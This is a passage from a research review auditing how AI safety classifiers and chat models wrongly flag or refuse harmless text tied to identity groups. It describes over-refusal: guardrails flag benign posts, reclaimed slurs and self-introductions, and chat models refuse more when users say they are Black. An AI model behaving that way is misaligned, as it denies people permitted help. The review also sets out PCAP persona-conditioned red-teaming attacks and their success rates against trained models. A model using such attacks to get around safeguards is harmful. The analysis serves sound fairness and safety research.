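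Proebsting and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for a text's length, whether it had been tagged because of a slur or slang term, and which other groups it concerned. Being related to a non-Christian religion still added 1.7 to the log-odds that Llama Guard would flag a harmless text, more than half of the 3.0 that "I'm a nurse" added in the worked example. But the regression did not control for what the texts said about religion.

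#### When only the group's name differs

Jigsaw's template sentences give a cleaner comparison because every group appears in the same kinds of sentence. On the templates, the excess for non-Christian religions disappeared, with ratios of 0.10 for OpenAI's service, 0.71 for Llama Guard and 0.85 for Claude. So much of the gap in ordinary comments probably came from what people write about these religions, or from how the systems react to such discussions, and less from the names alone.

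Other gaps appeared in the templates. OpenAI's service had a ratio of 3.59 for LGBT people, but it wrongly flagged only 79 of about 7,400 harmless sentences, or 1.1%. Claude had a ratio of 5.15 for white people, and it wrongly flagged 495 of roughly 1,500 harmless sentences, or about a third.

The template results may make OpenAI's service look better than it is, because OpenAI trained it on similar sentences. For several groups, the service wrongly flagged none of the template sentences, yet it showed large gaps between groups on ordinary comments. A developer who trains and tests on the same kind of sentence could easily miss a shortcut that affects real users.

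Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. By that standard, Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of texts related to men in the chatbot-style data, compared with about 8% of harmless texts overall. Violence was the most common theme in Claude's sampled errors, so stories about men may contain more fights and shootings. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the excess to identity alone because of such differences in content.

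### Unequal flag rates

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, used a simpler measure. For each service, they compared the share of comments flagged for a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with the share flagged for everyone else in the same category, such as people of other sexual orientations. They tested Perspective and the moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai on 1,147 political comments from Reddit and on comments released by Jigsaw that each mentioned a single identity.

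The differences for OpenAI's service on Jigsaw's comments were:

- sexual orientation: 13.2 percentage points
- gender: 7.4 points
- ethnicity: 5.1 points
- disability: 3.3 points

Sexual orientation produced the widest gaps at the other services too. These figures count every flag, right or wrong, so they are not differences in false positive rates. If comments about gay people are more often abusive, a perfect classifier would flag them more often. The measure also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group the service flagged more. The researchers repeated the comparison using only comments that a separate model had rated as negative towards the group. Sexual orientation still stood out, but negative comments can also differ in how abusive they are.

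Google's service looked the fairest by this measure, with gaps close to those of a classifier that flags at random, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did. A service that flags nearly everything will have small gaps between groups, but this does little for its users. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Google's gaps grew and Perspective's shrank.

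They also found that paraphrasing a comment often changed the verdict, which supports testing many sentence pairs before attributing a score difference to identity.

### Reclaimed slurs

Whether a reclaimed slur is harmful depends on who uses it, but a classifier given only the text can at best infer who wrote it.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested what Perspective appears to assume. They collected 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs used against Black people, gay people or women. Twenty-one people from these communities judged the posts containing the slur for their own group. For each post, they said whether a moderation system should report it if its author belonged to the group, and then whether it should if the author did not.

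The researchers compared the share of annotators who said "yes" with Perspective's score for an attack on identity. The table shows the average difference, where 0 would be perfect agreement:

| Slur aimed at | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts with the slur aimed at Black people were close to what annotators wanted for non-Black authors and far from what they wanted for Black authors. None of the 100 posts with that slur scored below 0.40. Perspective therefore tends to score a Black user's friendly use of the word as if a non-Black user had written it.

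The table can't be converted into a false positive rate, because the annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question. The comparison also assumes that a score of 0.40 means a 40% chance of an attack. The annotators came from networks for people who work in AI, so they may not be typical of their communities.

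#### Newer guardrails

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer models on the same posts, comparing four moderation systems with four general-purpose language models. The moderation systems were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. According to the annotators' majority votes, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

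WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the derogatory ones. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed posts, especially those with the slurs aimed at Black and gay people, and usually labeled them as hate, as it did derogatory posts. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment but gave some derogatory posts about women scores near zero.

The eight models had low agreement with the annotators overall. For the slur aimed at Black people, nearly every model agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. Specialised moderation models had no consistent advantage over general-purpose ones.

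ShieldGemma reads a written policy with each text, so Chance and Chang added a statement to it that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1, a combined measure of how well it identified reclaimed use, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain mainly to the model becoming more lenient overall, with no real improvement in telling the two uses apart, and warn that it could miss more real abuse.

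These results are less informative about the guardrails' normal use. WildGuard was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, but the researchers gave it social media posts. They also had to treat any "unsafe" verdict as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although a model could have flagged the post for another reason. Still, many websites may be replacing older comment filters with such models, where the failure would directly affect users.

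Making a classifier ignore the writer's stated group would keep the Muslim who asks about cleaning products from being flagged for their religion, but it would not help the classifier recognise a Black user's friendly use of a reclaimed slur.

### Refusals by chat models

A chat model's refusal differs from a classifier's flag. The model may refuse because of its safety training, its instructions or the earlier conversation, and a refusal does not come with a harm score. Studies of refusals have the advantage that they more often vary the identity of the person asking.

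*Dialect vs Demographics* (April 2026) found that chat model refusal rates were 7.5 percentage points higher when users said they were Black than when they said they were white. The difference nearly disappeared when dialect conveyed the identity instead.

Khorramrouz and Levy found that chat models also refuse harmful requests unevenly depending on which group is under attack. A later study, from January 2026, found uneven refusals when people asked models to detoxify text, or rewrite it without the abuse. These refusals are closer to false positives, because removing abuse is harmless whichever group the text attacks.

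#### The conflict over dialect

Dialect has a weak effect on chat models' refusals, but Sap and colleagues earlier found that tweet classifiers produced far more false positives for African American English than for white-aligned English. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different systems and tasks. The classifiers were trained to detect offensive tweets using labels from annotators who often marked the dialect as offensive. The refusal results measure whether a chat model helps with a request.

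The chat models may also have been worse at recognising sensitive requests written in dialect. If so, fewer refusals would partly reflect missed harm rather than fairer treatment. Comparing refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests in each dialect could test this guess.

Newer evidence about classifiers is inconclusive. Hartmann and colleagues sorted wrongful flags by hand and attributed 1% to 7% of them to dialect. Calculating false positive rates from those shares would also require knowing how many harmless texts in each dialect the services passed.

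### Comparing the audits

The audits agree most clearly that words for gay people can raise harm scores. "Gay" had an unusually large effect when Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names, and sexual orientation produced the widest gaps for all four services that Achara and Chhabra tested. Proebsting and colleagues found that Perspective gave harmless sentences about LGBT people from Jigsaw's templates a median score 3.6 times the overall median. However, Claude wrongly flagged ordinary comments about LGBT people slightly less often than other comments.

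OpenAI's service was the least biased in the swap tests, yet it had the widest gaps in overall flag rates and wrongly flagged comments about non-Christian religions twice as often as average. These findings are compatible because the last two come from comparing different texts, so they include the effects of topic and tone, which the swap tests exclude. The service may be responding strongly to the kinds of argument in which the word "Muslim" appears and only a little to the word itself.

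Perspective did comparatively well on neutral mentions of groups. They made up only 6% of its sampled errors, and its median scores for most groups in Proebsting and colleagues' data were close to the overall median. A plausible reason is that Jigsaw had worked on identity bias since at least 2017. Perspective still flagged harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, however.

Some of the audited systems are already out of date. Chance and Chang report that Perspective is deprecated and describe websites moving to language models for moderation. OpenAI still offers a moderation service, but the audits tested several versions of it, including text-moderation-001, text-moderation-007 and Omni-Moderation, and results for one version may not hold for the next. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are openly available, so researchers with copies can repeat the tests on exactly the same version.

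None of these five audits tested Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available OpenAI model that classifies text using a policy the developer supplies. The reclaimed-slur results suggest that using a newer model or a written policy doesn't automatically solve the problem, but they don't show how these two models would perform.

### Why the audits can't identify the cause

Companies disclose little about how they trained these systems. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the five services they studied and found that only Perspective's discussed where its training data came from. They suspect that the word "gay" appeared mostly in hateful training examples. That would fit what Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments, but auditors can't check it without seeing the data. Biased labels, a stereotype learned in pretraining or a poorly chosen threshold could also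 produce such a gap.

The case for blaming persona-written data is even weaker. In 2017, Jigsaw's classifier gave inflated toxicity scores to text containing "gay" after training on comments by real people, so this kind of error can occur without persona-written data. None of the audits shows that a tested service was trained on such data, so finding no gaps in a service wouldn't show that the data is safe either.

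The audits also provide little evidence about the users most likely to be affected. Persona-written attacks mainly describe the speaker, whereas most of the audited texts are about a group or aimed at one. The three broad audits did not compare ages or occupations. None of the five was designed to measure how often a guardrail blocks a harmless request because the person asking has mentioned being a nurse or a Muslim.

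## What happened when models were trained on persona-conditioned data?

Two studies from 2026 trained models on persona-conditioned data. One taught chat models to refuse persona-written attacks, and the other trained hate speech detectors on short monologues by invented people. The models in both studies caught more harmful text. Neither study measured how often its models flagged harmless text from particular kinds of speaker, so either could have produced a demographic shortcut without anyone noticing.

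### Training chat models on 300 attacks

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAP, a red-teaming method from IBM. Each persona has a gender, age, country of birth, job, education level, marital status, income, hobbies and life story. The published example is a divorced 60-year-old transport manager from Peru who once smuggled antiquities and now secretly funds rebel groups.

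These details appear in the finished prompts. A recurring opening was "As a", followed by the persona's job and a hobby. The researchers used GPT-OSS 120B, a large OpenAI model, to sort attacks by strategy. In early experiments, this opening caused the model to label too many of the prompts (20% to 25%) as role-play, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. Sorting attacks is a different task from detecting harm, but the error shows that an irrelevant self-introduction can affect how a large pretrained model classifies text.

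For the training experiment, the team collected 300 successful attacks, six for each of 50 harmful goals. They used small add-on modules to train three chat models to answer each attack with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the strategies used. The training set had no harmless examples.

They tested the models on 400 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 400 human-written attacks from HarmBench. If a refusal counts as a flag, the chat models can be assessed like safety classifiers:

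| Model | Stage | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Before training | 36.5% | 2.0% |
| | 1,000 steps | 99.3% | 6.5% |
| | 2,500 steps | 99.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| | 500 steps | 84.5% | 0% |
| | 2,500 steps | 86.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Before training | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| | 100 steps | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| | 2,500 steps | 99.0% | 5.8% |

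The percentages come from the published counts. The researchers' text reports a recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) of 0.96 to 1.00 after training, but the recall calculated from their counts for Llama is about 0.85.

The reported precision was 0.94 to 0.97, so at least 94% of the flagged prompts were harmful. But precision depends on the share of harmful prompts, and half of the test set was attacks. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, Granite's rates after 1,000 steps would produce about 99 correct flags and 644 false ones in every 10,000 prompts, for a precision of 13%.

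False positives roughly tripled for Granite and Qwen, and they kept rising with further training even after recall stopped improving. Morasso and colleagues attribute the increase to training only on harmful examples. They recommend balanced data and human review before anyone uses such a defence in production.

### Why the PCAP test could not reveal a shortcut

PCAP's training set has no harmless examples, so nothing in it would discourage models from associating self-introductions with refusal. The models had to distinguish harmless questions from attacks using what they had learned before this training.

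The test would have missed such a link because the researchers didn't add personas to the harmless prompts. For example, a trained model might refuse 60% of harmless prompts that state the writer's job and 4% of all others. If 4 of the 400 Dolly prompts state a job, that model would refuse about 18 prompts, compared with 16 if it had no shortcut. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two. To find the shortcut, the researchers could have written versions of the same 400 prompts in which the writer is a nurse, a student or a transport manager.

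PCAP's instructions specify pairs of characters with the same starting attributes, one morally questionable and the other benign. The researchers kept only the questionable characters. Harmless requests from the benign ones could have served as training examples or as a test. PCAP corresponds to the harmful-only arm of the four-arm experiment, with no other arm for comparison.

The results contain some indirect evidence. The trained models caught far more of the HarmBench attacks, which PCAP's personas did not write, so whatever the models learned about personas, they must also have learned other signs of an attack.

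The researchers also ran new PCAP attacks against the trained models. The share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeded fell from 100% to between 34% and 76% for Granite, depending on which model wrote the attacks, and from 49–91% to 8–31% for Qwen. The models could have improved by learning to recognise harm better or by learning to refuse anyone who began by mentioning a job and a hobby.

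Attacks on Llama, by contrast, still succeeded for 97% to 100% of goals, and its false positives barely changed, so it evidently did not refuse everything written in a persona's voice. It may still have learned a weaker shortcut, and the attacking model may have stopped mentioning the persona after some refusals.

### Hate speech detectors trained on PersonaHate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech detectors in *PersonaHate*. Unlike in PCAP's data, the same personas wrote both harmful and harmless texts, and the researchers balanced the labels for every target group. Both differences should reduce the risk of a shortcut.

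The researchers began with 2,285 personas. GPT-4o inferred 1,285 of them from posts on 4chan's political board, describing the kind of person who would have written each post. The other 1,000 came from PersonaHub, a general collection. The researchers call the first set hateful, but they selected its source posts using Perspective's score for identity attacks, and one published example is a man-versus-woman complaint about a television series.

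Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each persona expressed positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. After the researchers removed refusals, 791,283 texts remained. Six model judges classified every text, and a text counted as hate speech if at least four judges labeled it that way. By this rule, 13.9% of the texts were hate speech.

The share of texts labelled hate ranged from 3.5% for texts about atheists to 27.0% for texts about Jews. Without correction, this would have been the kind of imbalance that produces a demographic shortcut. The odds of a hate label were about ten times as high for texts about Jews as for texts about atheists, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds. For comparison, "I'm a nurse" added 3.0 to the log-odds in the worked example.

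To remove the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers of hate and non-hate texts for each group, up to 1,000 of each, so a group's name alone no longer predicts the label. If a group had fewer than 1,000 hate texts, they used all of them. The final set had 67,452 examples, half of them hate.

#### Results before and after training

The researchers tested the detectors on one collection of machine-written text and three collections of social media posts. The machine-written collection comes from *HateBench* (2025) and contains 7,838 texts about the same 34 groups, which three people labelled. The measure is F1, which combines the share of hateful texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The last two columns average the three human-written collections:

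| Model | Machine-written, before | After | Human-written, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24.6 | 83.4 | 4.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.9 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.5 | 86.1 | 37.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
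| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |

The general-purpose language models in the first four rows improved on both kinds of text. Llama-3.1-8B's average over all four collections rose from 70.7 to 78.4. The other four models were already hate speech or toxicity detectors, and nearly all of their gain was on machine-written text. Their scores on human-written posts fell in 5 of 12 comparisons. Part of what these detectors learned from PersonaHate seems to be how language models write hate speech.

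In a separate test on newer subjects of hate, such as vaccines and masks, training on only 540 persona-written examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 61.0 to 76.7. An unbalanced batch of that size might change a detector just as quickly, though nobody has tested this.

#### The weakest groups

Zhang and colleagues also picked 12 groups for which Qwen-2.5-0.5B did badly before training. They trained a separate detector for each group on about 2,000 texts about that group, and compared it with the detector trained on all 34 groups. These are the F1 scores on the machine-written collection:

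| Target group | Untrained | That group's data only | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Average of all 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

The researchers conclude that training on many groups helps even the weakest ones. But the detector in the last column also had more than 30 times as much training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. In another experiment, with a different model, they kept the training set at 10,000 examples and increased the number of groups from 5 to 34. Average F1 rose by 2.3 points according to their table, or 6.7 according to their text. Variety probably helps, but by much less than the 24-point gap between the last two columns.

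About 46% of the texts in the machine-written collection are hateful, so a detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 63. Detectors trained on a single group had a lower average F1.

### What F1 hides

F1 is calculated from correct flags, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false positives + false negatives)

The formula adds the two kinds of error together, so very different detectors can have the same score. The machine-written collection has 80 hateful texts about Asian people and, if the groups within each category are equal in size, about 145 harmless ones. Two hypothetical detectors could both match the trained detector's F1 of 67:

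| | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | 40 of 80 | 0 of 145 | 67 |
| Aggressive detector | 80 of 80 | 78 of 145 | 67 |

The second has a false positive rate of 54%, and the first has no false positives. The rise in F1 from 29 to 67 for Asian people could therefore have come with no over-flagging or a lot of it. The untrained model's scores were so low that it probably missed most hate speech. Such a detector can raise its F1 substantially by flagging more text, even if it also flags more harmless text.

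*PersonaHate* does not report false positive rates by group for any trained detector, in either its main results or its appendices. The test collection has human labels and records the target group of every text, so the researchers could have calculated these rates.

For one untrained system, their tables contain enough information to do this. Before building their dataset, they tested Llama Guard 3 and reported its precision and recall for each category of identity. Combining these with the number of hateful texts in each category gives approximate false positive rates:

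| Category | F1 | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 89.6 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Origin | 87.8 | 17.3% | 6.0% |
| Disability | 85.1 | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Gender | 84.2 | 22.7% | 5.4% |
| Race | 83.4 | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 78.3 | 27.0% | 8.3% |

Llama Guard 3 has a fairly low F1 on texts about gender but its lowest false positive rate, because most of its errors there are missed hateful texts. The gaps in false positive rates are small enough that chance could explain some of them. For individual groups, F1 ranged from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people, but those scores alone don't show whether Llama Guard 3 flagged too many texts about straight people or too few.

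### Balanced by target but not by persona

The equal numbers of hate and non-hate texts apply to the group that a text is about. They don't apply to the persona who speaks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the personas from 4chan produced hate in 21.3% of outputs, and the general ones did so in 6.8%. If every persona produced the same number of texts, the two sources would have contributed as follows:

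| Persona source | Personas | Outputs labelled hate | Share of all hate | Share of all non-hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 1,285 | 21.3% | 80% | 52% |
| PersonaHub | 1,000 | 6.8% | 20% | 48% |

The last two columns show calculated values, not published results. The balancing step picked texts by group and label, so the training set should have roughly the same proportions.

A sign that reliably identified a 4chan persona would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.52, or about 1.5, and would add only 0.4 to the log-odds of hate in a simple additive classifier. The training set would also contain about 17,500 harmless texts by these personas, and pretrained models can learn from far fewer counterexamples. A strong shortcut based on the speaker therefore seems less likely here than with PCAP.

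The underlying rates, 21.3% and 6.8%, are uncertain. The researchers say they measured both on texts by GPT-4o-mini, but elsewhere they report that only 3.6% of that model's texts were hateful, which is too low to be an average of the two. Weighted by the number of personas, the two rates average 15%. This is close to the 13.9% reported for all eight models together, so the rates may describe texts from all eight. Either way, the 80% is a rough estimate.

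The most likely shortcut from this imbalance is political. GPT-4o's descriptions of the 4chan personas include a "politically conservative individual" and a disillusioned opponent of Hillary Clinton with a background in law enforcement. If the monologues reveal such details, a detector could learn to give a conservative's harmless remark about immigrants a slightly higher score than the same remark from someone else. Nobody has counted how often the monologues reveal the speaker's politics, job or other traits.

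Three people rated a sample of the 4chan personas and marked only 3.2% as stereotypical. But they compared one persona at a time with its source post. *Marked Personas* showed, using flattering self-descriptions, that a group's portrayal can be stereotyped overall even if each individual description looks reasonable.

The stored records would allow a direct test, because each one includes the persona, its source, the target group and the judges' votes. A researcher could hold back some harmless texts from training and check whether the trained detector flags those written by 4chan personas more often than those written by general personas about the same groups. The test would still depend on the judges having labeled the texts correctly.

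### Bias from the model judges

The six judges were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3. Earlier audits had found identity-related errors in versions of the last two or in closely related models. Voting can remove errors that only one or two judges make, but not errors that most of them share.

Zhang and colleagues chose the four-vote rule by testing the judges on HateXplain's human-labelled posts. The rule caught 91.8% of the hateful posts with a precision of 74.2%. These figures and the published accuracy imply that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless posts.

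The judges each flagged between about 22% and 47% of harmless posts. If their errors had been independent, only about 9% of harmless posts would have been flagged by four or more judges. The actual share was well over twice that, so the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in HateXplain's labels, which would make every judge look wrong at once.

The voting rule did better on PersonaHate's own texts. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 400 texts, and on 98% of the 281 on which all three agreed. This suggests the labels are reliable overall. But the sample included only about 12 texts per target group, too few to reveal a bias against one group, and the researchers did not report results by group.

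#### Evidence that judges share biases

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models as annotators on pairs of short messages with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. Eighteen of the 19 rated the African American English versions as toxic more often, by an average of about 9 percentage points. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of PersonaHate's judges.

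First names had much less effect than dialect. Eighteen models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as more aggressive, but by an average of only 1.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant for just one model. Törnberg warns that comparing a small sample of model labels with human labels is unlikely to reveal such biases. Switching to another model is also unlikely to help, since models from nine organisations mostly erred in the same direction. The dialect test used 20 pairs of messages for toxicity, all written for the study, so the 9-point difference may not hold for ordinary text.

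Model judges can also be less accurate for some target groups. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel the collection of machine-written texts that Zhang and colleagues used for testing. It labeled about 18% of the harmless texts (748) as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. Its F1 ranged from 75 for texts about Asian people to 96 for texts about Christians. GPT-5-mini was not one of PersonaHate's judges, but a developer who used it to label training data would introduce these uneven errors into that data.

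Becker and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini to label a new test collection. OpenAI's moderation service performed best on it, and they suspect this was partly because OpenAI made both models. PersonaHate's detectors did not have this advantage in testing, because people labelled all four test collections.

Human labels can also be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer who replaces model judges with people still has to check who those people are and how they label different dialects.

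#### How a labelling error reaches the detector

As the nurse example showed, a moderate labelling bias may have little effect when harmless examples are plentiful. Balancing the labels can make the same bias more serious for groups that are rarely the target of hate in the data.

Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts about every group. The 1% is invented, but the text counts come from the dataset. About 150 of the 5,515 texts labelled as hate against Jews would then be harmless, or 3%, compared with about 240 of the 872 labelled as hate against atheists, or 28%. All 872 went into the training set because the researchers needed every hate example they could get, so the detector would have been trained on those 240 harmless texts as examples of hate.

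The judges' disagreements could have the opposite effect. The 87,602 texts with two or three votes for hate counted as harmless. For white people, there were more of these borderline texts (3,843) than texts labelled hate (2,943). They made up about 20% of the texts about white people that were labelled harmless, compared with 7% for straight people. A detector trained on this data might learn to be more lenient towards borderline remarks about white people, even though the data contained equal numbers of hate and non-hate texts about both groups.

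### Other detectors trained on synthetic data

No other published safety classifier appears to have been both trained on persona-written text and tested on harmless text by demographic group. Studies of synthetic training data without personas come somewhat closer, but they also tend to lack such a test.

In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) added about 30,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 real social media posts. In some versions, they told the generating model which category of identity to write about, for both hateful and harmless posts, hoping to keep the detector from treating identity terms as signs of hate. Training on the enlarged data raised F1 by more than 10% for hate related to origin, religion and disability. Simpler methods of altering existing posts often worked better than generated text, and combining the two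 usually worked best.

Their data filtering could have worked against their aim. They trained a classifier on the same 1,000 real posts and discarded any synthetic example whose intended label didn't match the classifier's prediction. If that classifier was already too likely to label posts containing the word "Muslim" as harmful, the filter would have removed harmless posts about Muslims, which are the most useful examples for correcting the error. This is an inference from the method, but Gardner and colleagues' analysis of selective filtering predicts the same imbalance.

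In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) treat the labels that come with generated examples as weak and cleaning as essential. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that model annotators can rely on surface cues and flag harmless statements that mention sensitive groups. Cleaning with such an annotator could introduce a shortcut even when the generated text was balanced.

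In medicine, a classifier's verdict should sometimes depend on personal details such as age or sex, because a dose that is safe for a healthy adult may be dangerous for a child or a pregnant woman. *MedGuardBench* (2026) fine-tuned several guardrails, including versions of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, to read a patient's profile before judging whether a situation was safe. The original guardrails did not account for the patient. For a system trained this way, a change in score after an identity swap doesn't by itself prove that it learned a shortcut. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which differences are mistakes.

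## Do balanced personas and identity swaps remove the shortcut?

Having the same personas write both harmful and harmless prompts should remove most of a demographic shortcut, because it removes the imbalance that causes the shortcut. Identity swaps take less work, but used alone they can spread a penalty to every group without reducing it. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy directly against a shortcut about the speaker in persona-written attacks. The evidence comes mainly from classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, where some remedies let more harmful text through.

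### Persona-balanced generation

In persona-balanced generation, a developer uses the same personas, in the same proportions, to write harmful and harmless examples. For Marisol, the invented nurse whose seed prompt was about someone else's bank account, the steps could be:

1. Write a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, on the same subject and equally specific. Hers could be about getting back into her own account.
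2. Assign personas to these pairs of requests at random, so that no judge model decides which identities suit which crimes.
3. Have one language model write both requests as the same persona, with the same instructions about tone and length.
4. Check the label of each finished prompt. If either prompt has drifted from its intended label, or the model refused to write it, redo or discard the whole pair.
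5. Count the identity markers in each half. If a simple classifier can predict the label from the markers alone, the model has expressed the personas more strongly in one half than in the other.

Discarding whole pairs matters because models refuse unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same prompts for PersonaHate, Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. The share of hate speech in the usable text ranged from 3.6% to 18.7% across models. If a model refuses mainly the harmful half, or refuses some personas more than others, a set planned to be balanced becomes unbalanced. And if one model writes most of the harmful text, a classifier can also use that model's style to predict the label.

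#### Why ordinary harmless text is not enough

In the earlier example, "I'm a nurse" appeared in 2,000 of 10,000 harmful prompts and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones, and a simple classifier gave a nurse's harmless question a 73% chance of being harmful. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts, none from nurses. Harmful prompts now make up a third of the data instead of half, which halves the starting odds of harm. But the phrase's share of the harmless prompts also halves, so its likelihood ratio doubles from 20 to 40, which cancels the drop in the starting odds.

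The two changes cancel out, and the nurse's score stays at 73%. The score for the same question without the phrase falls from about 10% to 5%, so the extra data helps everyone except nurses. If the operator then lowers the threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate constant, the classifier will flag more nurses than before.

The balance also has to hold across the whole training set, not just the persona-written part. Suppose the phrase appears in 500 of 5,000 harmful persona prompts and in 500 of their 5,000 harmless counterparts. If the developer adds 20,000 ordinary harmless prompts without it, the phrase appears in 10% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. Having personas rewrite some of the ordinary prompts would bring the ratio back towards 1.

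Dixon and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia comments fits this reasoning. Adding harmless text about the affected groups to the training data narrowed the gap in false positive rates, but adding random article text did not.

#### ToxiGen as a precedent

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to generate both toxic and benign text for every group. They wanted to avoid the imbalance in text scraped from the web. In one social media collection, for example, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic.

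ToxiGen used GPT-3 to write 274,186 harmless and toxic statements about 13 minority groups, with between 10,000 and 11,600 of each kind for every group. Each prompt gave GPT-3 examples of one kind, and GPT-3 wrote another sentence like them. The harmless examples initially came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones came from hate forums and Reddit. Almost none of the generated statements contain slurs or swearing, so a classifier can't separate the two kinds by looking for rude words.

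They then fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers on the data and tested them on three collections of human-written text. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, and the AUC of the other classifier, a version of RoBERTa, rose by 0.05 to 0.09. These gains show that balanced synthetic data can be useful for training, but they are overall figures rather than false positive rates by group, so they don't show that the shortcut weakened.

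The labels are a weak point because Hartvigsen and colleagues assigned them by the kind of example they had shown GPT-3, toxic or harmless. When people checked 125 statements from the main generation method, they agreed with 95.2% of the "harmless" labels but only 67.7% of the "toxic" ones. If those rates hold throughout, roughly a quarter of the statements that people would not call toxic have a toxic label. A dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless labels can therefore still label many harmless mentions of a group as toxic.

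Harmless and toxic statements also differ in length, and the direction depends on the group. Harmless statements about women average 64 characters and toxic ones 81, while harmless statements about Asian people average 93 and toxic ones 77. A classifier could learn to combine length with the group's name to predict toxicity, even though neither is evidence of harm.

ToxiGen balances the groups that a text is about and has no personas. PersonaHate added personas, but Zhang and colleagues balanced its labels only by target. A researcher could draw a training set from the same corpus and balance it by speaker as well.

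#### The cost in missed harm

Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks a classifier misses after persona-balanced training. Testing on attacks from the same personas would overstate any increase in missed attacks. A classifier with a shortcut does well on that test because self-introductions in the test set really do predict harm, so removing the shortcut will lower the score without making the classifier any worse at recognising attacks by real people. To measure the actual increase, a developer needs attacks that people wrote or that a different generator produced.

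### Identity swaps

To train with identity swaps, a developer copies an example, replaces one identity marker with another and keeps the label. If "gay" appears mainly in toxic comments, the developer adds copies of those comments with "gay" changed to "straight" or "Christian", which makes the identity term less predictive of the label.

Adding identity-swapped copies to the training data helped surprisingly little in one early test. Garg and colleagues did this with Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words. On harmless comments from another forum, the average difference in toxicity score between swapped versions fell only from 0.140 to 0.127. On harmless template sentences, it rose from 0.180 to 0.226. "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82, down from 0.98.

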